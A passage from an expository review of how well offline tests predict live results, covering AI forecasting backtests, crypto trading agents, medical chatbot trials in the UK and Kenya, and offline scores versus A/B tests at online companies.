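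Some researchers suggested, based on backtests, that language models rivalled human forecasters as early as 2024, when professionals were still clearly ahead in a Metaculus contest. The backtests and the contest used different systems, questions and human forecasters, so the disagreement does not prove that leakage caused it. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, does not accept the backtests as conclusive, partly because many of the researchers who ran them admit to problems with leakage.

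A system can also score well in a live test by copying other people's forecasts. For questions taken from forecasting platforms, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that a program that simply repeated this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores about 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, not even those from superforecasters, who also saw the price.

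FABENCH blocks known prediction-market sites, and its best agents still matched Polymarket's prices on 54 questions. This suggests current agents can equal a market without copying it. But FABENCH is a backtest, and its developers wrote some of the questions when the outcomes were already visible.

### The same trading methods before and after

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 trading methods on 2025 cryptocurrency prices and selected the best of each type for paper trading, in which a method trades at live prices with simulated money. Paper trading ran from 4 June to 21 September 2026, with the methods' settings unchanged. The table shows the returns of five of the 14 methods with published results for both stages.

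| Method | Backtest, 2025 | Paper trading, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GATs (predicts prices) | +71.7% | −8.8% |
| TCN (predicts prices) | +62.9% | −33.2% |
| XGBoost (predicts prices) | +41.9% | +27.5% |
| MacroHFT (learns by trial and error) | −10.1% | +38.1% |
| Qwen (language model) | −68.6% | +37.8% |
| Buying and holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | +30.4% |

All eight price-prediction methods made money in the backtest, but six of them lost money in paper trading. The other six of the 14 methods lost money in the backtest but made money in paper trading. The backtest and paper-trading rankings agreed on the order of only 31 of the 91 pairs of methods, a Kendall's τ of −0.32. Choosing a method by its 2025 return would have been worse than choosing at random, but 14 related methods in one later period are too few to establish a general rule.

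Most of the reversal probably came from the change in the market, not the practicalities of placing orders. Yu and colleagues also list backtested returns for what is evidently the paper-trading period, since the return from holding Bitcoin is identical in both. The backtested returns differ from the paper-trading returns by a median of only 3.4 percentage points. A backtest can therefore simulate trading fairly accurately and still predict later profits poorly.

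Live contests between trading agents have a similar weakness. The agents cannot see the results in advance, but in a rising market the winner may simply be the one that holds the most shares. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in which each agent received $10,000 in simulated money in November 2025 and traded American shares every hour. In 91 simulated runs of six language models, Wang found that exposure to the market and to broad investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. No run had statistically significant alpha, the part of the return that such exposure does not explain.

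### Short periods and linked events

Live trading tests are usually too short to distinguish skill from luck. Yu and colleagues gave the best paper traders real money from 24 August to 21 September 2026. Over four weeks, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 3.5, so a worthless strategy could easily have a ratio of 5 or −5. Chance also affects what a language model does, and a live test cannot be repeated to average this out. In Wang's simulations, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models of 2026.

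A forecasting contest can also provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests, because many answers may depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from September 2024, when many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. If the race is even, a system that treats one candidate's victory as certain has about a 50% chance of an excellent score, while a system that allows for both results will do moderately well either way. When many systems compete, some will have bet on the right candidate, so the winner's score probably overstates its skill, just as the best result from many backtests does. A system is less likely to stay lucky if it is tested over several separate periods, each with a new starting date.

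Confirming a small lead in accuracy takes many questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its system in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's live test covered 64 markets. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question, the standard error over 64 independent questions is 0.0125, about four times the lead in the backtest.

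### Trades that move prices

A backtest uses prices that other people's trades produced, but a large order changes the price as it goes through. Wang's benchmark estimates this cost as

cost = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

For a share whose price typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the daily volume costs an extra 0.2%, and an order for 25% costs an extra 1%. A strategy that would otherwise earn 0.3% per trade therefore makes money at the smaller size and loses money at the larger one. Paper trading cannot show this effect because simulated orders never reach the market. Trading with real money can, but only for the amounts traded, so a fund that tests a strategy with $10,000 learns little about how it would perform with $100 million.

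## Language models giving medical help, from exam questions to patients

A trading program can place its own orders, so testing it alone covers most of what it will do in use. A medical chatbot also depends on its user, who has to describe the problem well enough for the chatbot to recognise it and then decide what to do about the answer. Language models score highly on medical licensing exams, but exam questions already include the important facts, and nobody has to act on the answers.

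### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much worse language models perform when ordinary people use them. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

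Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios, which addressed the reader as the patient and described conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions they considered relevant, and an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on their combined list. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

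When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots, which implies a share of somewhat under half.

The models were much worse at choosing the level of care. On their own, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, so even people who followed them perfectly would often have chosen the wrong level. People using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

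### Where the correct answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before and after the chatbot made its suggestions.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names one when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
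| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation. This happened partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

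The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

At least another 34 points were lost after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This is understandable, since people without medical training have few ways to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

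The 34% in this result is the rate of correct diagnoses in the participants' final answers. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, misreports it as the rate at which the chatbots made the correct diagnosis. The distinction matters to a developer because better medical knowledge would do little for users who cannot recognise the right answer when a chatbot gives it.

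### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. For every scenario and model, the model's score on these questions was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition with its help. In several cases, the model scored over 80% and that share was below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results, so they did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard.

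An exam question violates the same-information condition because it supplies details that a patient may not think to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's experience and a case already put into words. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

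Language models score lower on tests that imitate more of a doctor's work. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on tests of practical tasks. However, the two kinds of test contain different problems and use different scoring, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. The lower scores also don't necessarily predict performance with patients any better.

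Simulated patients, like the simulated customers used to test service agents, at least have to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues replaced each participant with a language model instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human results. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right level of care either in all ten conversations or in none.

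A simulation that overestimates scores overall could still show which scenarios are harder. To test this, the researchers fitted a line relating the human score on each scenario to the simulated one. A coefficient of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people did too, while 0 would mean no relationship.

| Model consulted | Coefficient for level of care | Coefficient for relevant conditions |
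|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For level of care with GPT-4o, a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only about three points among real users. For naming conditions, the simulated results did not usefully predict the real ones. Each coefficient is based on ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide. They rule out a close match between simulated and real users, but not a modest relationship.

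Developers still rely on simulated patients. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used them to validate a symptom tool from the health technology company Verily before its release, with doctors reviewing the results. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 served as a triage tool, the simulated patient and the LLM judge, though people also rated some of the output. A simulated patient and a tool built on the same model may misinterpret each other's messages unusually rarely, in which case the test would miss the failures that Bean and colleagues found between people and chatbots.

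### How far the Oxford result extends

The trial's participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each to read about someone else's symptoms, so they had less reason than a real patient to keep asking questions. They also couldn't check whether a pain was getting worse, because they knew only what the text said. But the scenarios gave them a clear description to copy from, whereas a frightened person at home has to find the words. We can't tell from the trial which of these differences matters more. The trial also covered common conditions, for which a web search may work particularly well.

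The trial's models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them will also do better. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. In July 2025, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China completed a larger trial comparing people using a language model with people using a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 people, according to the registry entry *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, but its results also seem to be unpublished.

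Most of the newer evidence comes from tests of the software alone. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to variations on 60 written cases, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

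Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that this test of ChatGPT Health did not resemble normal use, because the product had to choose among four lettered options and could not ask questions. They gave five newer models 17 scenarios, both in this exam format and as messages written in a patient's style, and found that the format changed the triage results. The objection weakens the 52% as an estimate of what happens to the product's users. But the patient-style messages were still synthetic, since researchers wrote them, and they cannot show what real patients would leave out or ignore.

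Language models can help some users a great deal with diagnosis. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of written cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know which details to give the model and can judge its suggestions. The cases were also hard for students without a model, which left more room for it to help. The Oxford result is therefore evidence about members of the public with everyday complaints and does not apply to trained users.

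### AI Consult on written cases and in clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult for trained users. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a year's internship, provide most of the care in its clinics. AI Consult is part of the software they use to write their notes. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule. The model works from a clinician's notes, so patients don't need to know which symptoms matter.

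Researchers have evidence at three levels for this kind of tool in Kenya, and the first is written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five language models with answers from Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For expert knowledge, the doctors averaged 2.76 and the models 4.25 to 4.73. For avoiding serious harm, the doctors averaged 3.16 and the models 4.29 to 4.68.

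These results support testing such models in clinics, but they do not measure AI Consult. The study did not include GPT-4o, and its models answered questions directly instead of checking a clinician's notes. The comparison may also be biased toward the models. The doctors wrote their answers by hand in 10 to 15 minutes, without knowing which qualities the raters would score, and just over half of them had less than a year's experience.

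Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult itself in live use. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

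The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, and clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved almost as often as those who never saw them. Penda then sped up the software, coached staff and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians without the tool. The 13% reduction in treatment errors was measured after these changes, so it reflects both the software and Penda's effort to get clinicians to use it.

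The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. A clinician who wrote down advice to come back if a fever persisted could get a better rating than one who gave the same advice without recording it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

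Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports can also mislead. Patients who the raters thought had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

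### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients much more closely. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients of the 103 officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who did not know the patient's group decided which events counted as treatment failures.

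| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rated diagnosis | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Rated treatment | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients' outcomes, with and without AI Consult | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure |
| Patients without follow-up | About 60% | About 1% |

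The trial's ratings cover 2,000 visits and were again better with the tool. If 70% of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% were appropriate with it. The increase is smaller than 74% because odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening.

Treatment failure was slightly more common in the AI Consult group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored AI Consult, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

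### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

The trial randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, and the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. An imbalance like this can reverse a result, as in the earlier example where doctors gave the better dose mostly to sicker patients. Researchers can adjust for this one because each patient's clinic is on record, whereas how sick a patient looked in the earlier example was not.

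The table gives invented figures for two clinics.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4%) | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3%) |
| Clinic B | 40 failures in 4,000 patients (1%) | 15 failures in 2,000 patients (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 80 failures in 5,000 patients (1.6%) | 105 failures in 5,000 patients (2.1%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but failures are more common overall among patients treated with it, because most of them came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted analysis in the Kenyan trial largely compares patients within the same clinic and also accounts for differences in failure rates between clinicians.

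The adjusted figure is the better guide because the groups clearly differed in where their patients came from. It still depends on a statistical model based on only 196 failures, about two per clinician. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The AI group also lost 61 patients to follow-up, compared with 29 in the control group. That difference of 32 is substantial relative to 102 failures, even though it is tiny relative to 4,693 patients.

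### Neither benefit nor its absence

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 contains the odds ratios that fit the data reasonably well, ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure with AI Consult to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Because the interval includes both no effect (an odds ratio of 1) and large reductions, the trial did not establish whether AI Consult has a benefit. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, but an effect that large is unlikely because it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5, which lies outside the interval.

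The paper's abstract states that AI Consult was safe but did not reduce treatment failure. The data support the weaker claim that the trial did not detect a reduction. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to show that the tool is equally safe when it comes to rare harms.

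Several features of the trial may have made a real effect harder to detect. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so there was less to improve than in many clinics. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have already learned from using AI Consult. Penda offered no new incentives to follow the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and another 57.3% in part.

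### Process measures and patient outcomes

Process measures record what clinicians do, such as whether they write down an appropriate treatment plan, while patient outcomes record what happens to the patient afterwards. Process measures are attractive because every visit provides one and a tool affects them directly. AI Consult improved them in both studies, and there is a small sign that treatment changed as well as the notes. In an analysis the researchers added later, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the language model cost $0.04 per patient.

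Care that raters judge to be better may still make little difference to patients within 14 days. Many primary care patients recover from a cold or a stomach upset whatever the clinician prescribes. Others have conditions such as high blood pressure, where the harm from poor treatment takes years to appear. Judging by the figures in the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of the patients reached by telephone said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors evidently did not stop patients from recovering, so preventing some of them could not have changed the number of recoveries much.

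AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 visits. If 20 patients per 1,000 have a treatment failure without the tool, between 18 and 19 would have one with it. That would be a real benefit, but a trial of 9,691 patients had almost no chance of detecting it.

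### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients depends on the size of the difference and on how common the outcome is. For rates p₁ and p₂ in the two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × D

patients in each group. D is the design effect, which allows for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a value of 1.5. The table applies it throughout, before any allowance for patients lost to follow-up.

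| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 7,000 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | About 164,000 |
| 10% | 7.5% | About 6,000 |

The trial aimed for 9,000 patients, enough to detect the halving in the top row but far too few to detect a reduction of a quarter. The rates of 0.4% and 0.3% are the trial's rates of hospitalisation or death. Agweyu and colleagues report that simulations after the trial also showed that more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect a difference in such rare events, and they decided not to extend the trial.

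The bottom row shows a smaller trial, restricted to patients who have a 10% risk of treatment failure. It could detect a one-quarter reduction in that risk with about 6,000 people. Its result would apply only to those patients, but they are the ones for whom a better diagnosis is most likely to matter.

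## Product changes, offline scores and randomised live tests

The two Kenyan studies needed thousands of patients to compare rated care with patients' outcomes for a single tool. An online company can make the same kind of comparison for hundreds of changes to its product, because its software assigns users at random, its logs record who books, buys or returns, and a test may take only a week. If developers also score each change offline, then with enough changes the company can check how well differences in the offline score predict differences in the live outcome.

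Companies want to know whether offline scores predict live results because live tests are scarce. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta each measurement of user engagement takes seven days, and a typical experiment covers only a handful of the versions that teams would like to compare. Developers could use a reliable offline score to choose which versions to test first. They could even use it in place of some live tests, as a surrogate for the live outcome.

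### Booking.com's comparison

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports an early comparison of offline and live results for 23 pairs of models at the travel website Booking.com. Each pair included a model that had already proved its value in a live test and a new model that might replace it. The offline measure was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct item. The live measure was a business result such as the share of visitors who book.

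Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline and live improvement. With 23 pairs, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so the data are evidence against a strong positive relationship but not against a weak one.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A product may have already gained all it can from better predictions. The new model may also agree with the old one in most cases, so few users notice any difference. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time and a successor that corrects half of its errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. The two models differ for only about 15% of users.

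Some improvements to a model also do harm. One model, built to increase clicks, learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. Visitors clicked on them, but the extra choice made them less likely to book. Very accurate predictions can unsettle customers, and a more complex model can slow the site down. When Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%.

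Every new model in the comparison was tested against a proven one, so the result is about improving models that already worked. It does not show that offline scores fail to separate good models from bad ones.

### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg (2026), who works at the music service Spotify, argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that an offline score can replace a live test before a release only if changes in the score predict changes in the outcome across comparable product changes. Most checks of offline scores do not test this.

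| Level | What it establishes | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The score matches people's opinion of a single reply | An LLM judge's grades beside human grades |
| System | The score ranks different models as people do | Benchmark rankings beside people's preferences |
| User | Within one live test, the change affects the outcome only through what the score measures | Score and outcome for the same users |
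| Change | Across many changes, a difference in the score predicts a difference in the outcome | Past changes with both an offline score and a live test |

Agreement with human graders belongs to the first level. Suppose an LLM judge grades the politeness of a support chatbot exactly as people do, and the chatbot's score rises by ten points after developers rewrite its instructions. The number of repeat calls may not fall if customers were calling back because the chatbot could not find their orders. Using human grades to forecast repeat calls would lead to the same mistake. Medical surrogates such as blood pressure can also mislead, because they can correlate with survival across patients even when treatments that improve them do not lengthen lives.

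The third level does not guarantee the fourth either. Suppose two changes each raise a chatbot's score for completeness by five points. More complete answers lead users in the first test to return more often and users in the second to return less often. Both changes work entirely through completeness, but the same gain in score goes with opposite results. Schultzberg proves that a score can also predict the direction of every live result even though the third condition fails in every test.

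Evidence from the lower levels can still justify using a score to choose what to test. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) had language models stand in for users and choose between two playlists or lists of news articles. They checked these choices against recorded user behaviour, not live tests, and recommend the method only for deciding which systems to test live. Unlike off-policy evaluation, the method doesn't require records of users seeing the lists that the new systems would produce.

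### How noise hides a real relationship

A company that compares its past scores with its past live tests may underestimate how well the score predicts, because both measurements contain noise. The offline test uses a limited number of cases, and the live test a limited number of users. The reliability of each measurement is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between changes:

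reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

If the two sources of noise are unrelated, the squared correlation that the company observes is

observed R² = reliability of score × reliability of live result × true R²

This shrinkage is called attenuation. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. For the live result, both variances are 0.09 and the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as

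0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Attenuation probably does not explain the Booking.com result. If the measurements were as noisy as in this example, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as a correlation of about 0.49, well above the upper limit of 0.26. But the actual noise may have been greater, and a weaker relationship could easily have gone undetected.

A company can correct for attenuation by subtracting the variance of the noise, which it can estimate from the size of each test. The correction can mislead if the offline score and the live result come from the same user sessions, because their errors are then correlated. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.3, the average estimate of R² was 0.86 when the true value was 0.6.

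Selecting which changes to test live causes another error. Many companies run a live test only after a change passes some offline check, so their records contain a narrow range of scores. The corrected R² can then come out as 1, because the calculation subtracts too much noise relative to the remaining spread of scores. Schultzberg gives a formula to correct this, but the company must know what the old check was to use it.

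### A rule for shipping, testing or dropping a change

Once a company has estimated the relationship, it can calculate the chance that a new change with a given score would fail to improve the live outcome. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company ships the change without a live test if that chance is at most some limit, such as 10%. It drops the change if the chance that it would help is at most 10%, and runs a live test in all other cases.

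The running example is a support chatbot. The offline score is the share of replies that a judge considers correct, and the live outcome is the share of requests that the chatbot resolves for good. Past changes raised the score by 0.5 percentage points on average and the outcome by 0.05. With the variances given above and a true R² of 0.6, the prediction for a new change is

predicted live effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (change in score − 0.5)

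with a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the prediction. A change that raises the score by 1 point has a predicted live effect of 0.10 points, but there is a 33% chance that it does not help at all, so it needs a live test. At a score gain of 2.94 points, the predicted effect is 0.28 and the risk falls to 10%. The company therefore ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points, drops those that lose at least 3.02, and tests the rest.

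In this example, the company uses the rule to ship 14% of changes and drop 6%, but it still has to test the other 80% live, even though the relationship is fairly strong. If the true R² were 0.3, the company would have to test 97%.

These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. In simulations, companies had to estimate it from past changes and used the rule to try to keep useless or harmful changes to at most 5% of those they shipped. With 100 past changes to learn from, one simulated company in five exceeded that limit. With 400, about one in 17 did.

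The past changes must also be comparable with the new one. Schultzberg simulated a company that combined two kinds of change, one resembling edits to a chatbot's instructions and the other replacements of its underlying model. The true R² was 0.72 for instruction edits, 0.02 for model replacements and 0.27 for the mixture. When the company applied a rule based on the mixture to model replacements, 10.6% of the replacements it shipped did not help, about twice the intended 5%. A rule based on model replacements alone would have sent every replacement to a live test.

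If one kind of product change tends to lower both the offline score and the live result, and another tends to raise both, pooling them can give an R² of 0.81 even when the score doesn't predict the live result within either kind. Developers choosing between two wordings of a prompt therefore learn little from evidence that a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones.

### When an LLM judge treats two versions differently

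A judge that makes mistakes can still measure a change correctly if it makes them equally often for both versions. Suppose 63% of the old chatbot's replies are correct and 65% of the new one's. The judge accepts 90% of correct replies and rejects 95% of incorrect ones. The table shows the results if it is equally accurate for both versions, and if it accepts only 87% of the new version's correct replies.

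| | Old version | New version | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Replies accepted by an equally accurate judge | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 points |
| Replies accepted by a judge less sensitive to the new version | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

Errors that are equal across versions shrink every measured gain by 15% and leave the order of the versions unchanged. But a three-point difference in sensitivity between versions turns a real gain of 2.0 into a measured loss of 0.25. More test cases do not correct this, because they only narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

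Such differences are plausible because language models tend to rate their own text more highly. A language model used as a judge may therefore score a chatbot more leniently or more strictly after a company replaces the model behind the chatbot, while a small edit to the chatbot's instructions may have no such effect.

To correct the error, developers have to calculate the judge's accuracy for each version, using replies that people have graded. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 87%, they would need about 1,800 replies from each version that people had graded as correct. If developers know only that the judge's accuracy may differ by up to three points between versions, a measured change of −0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

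### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. Schultzberg excluded tests with too few views and tests from a period when the randomisation had failed, which left 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

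Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the R² was still only 0.023 after correction for noise. With a 10% limit on risk, a headline would have needed a gain of 134 points to skip a live test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule required live tests for all 183 changes.

The judge rated how informative the headlines were, not how likely people were to click them, so this result does not show that language models cannot predict clicks. A headline that holds back the point of the story may attract more clicks because it is less informative. A judge asked which headline people would click might have done better. Grouping the headline changes into ten kinds did not reveal a clear relationship either, but each group contained only 9 to 27 changes, too few to rule one out.

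### Scores that did predict live results

Offline scores predicted live results much better at Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search models by mixing both models' results into one list and recording which model's products customers bought. This method, called interleaving, needs far fewer users than an A/B test. One model was significantly better in 101 pairs, and the most predictive offline scores were higher for that model in 97% of those pairs.

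Those scores counted a product as relevant to a search if customers had bought it, so they closely resembled the live outcome. Scores based on an estimated probability of purchase picked the winner in only 66% to 78% of the 101 pairs. They distinguished between models at least as consistently as the other scores, so here, as at Upworthy, a precise score could still predict the live result poorly.

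Conversational assistants are harder to score because a conversation has no single outcome to count, such as a purchase. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours of a conversation. They ran each version of an assistant on 4,832 fixed cases, averaged the classifier's scores, and used past live tests to convert the differences between versions into predicted changes in engagement over several days. The conversion also used facts known in advance, such as whether the new version came from a more capable model tier than the old one.

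The researchers then applied the method, without further changes, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The table groups these by whether the two versions came from the same tier. F1 combines the share of predicted effects that were correct with the share of real effects the method detected, and a perfect score is 100%. A wrong direction means the method predicted a gain where the live test showed a significant loss, or the reverse.

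| | All 113 | Different tiers (35) | Same tier (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, classifier score alone | 34.3% | 3.0% | 63.0% |
| F1, converted score | 81.1% | 97.1% | 66.7% |
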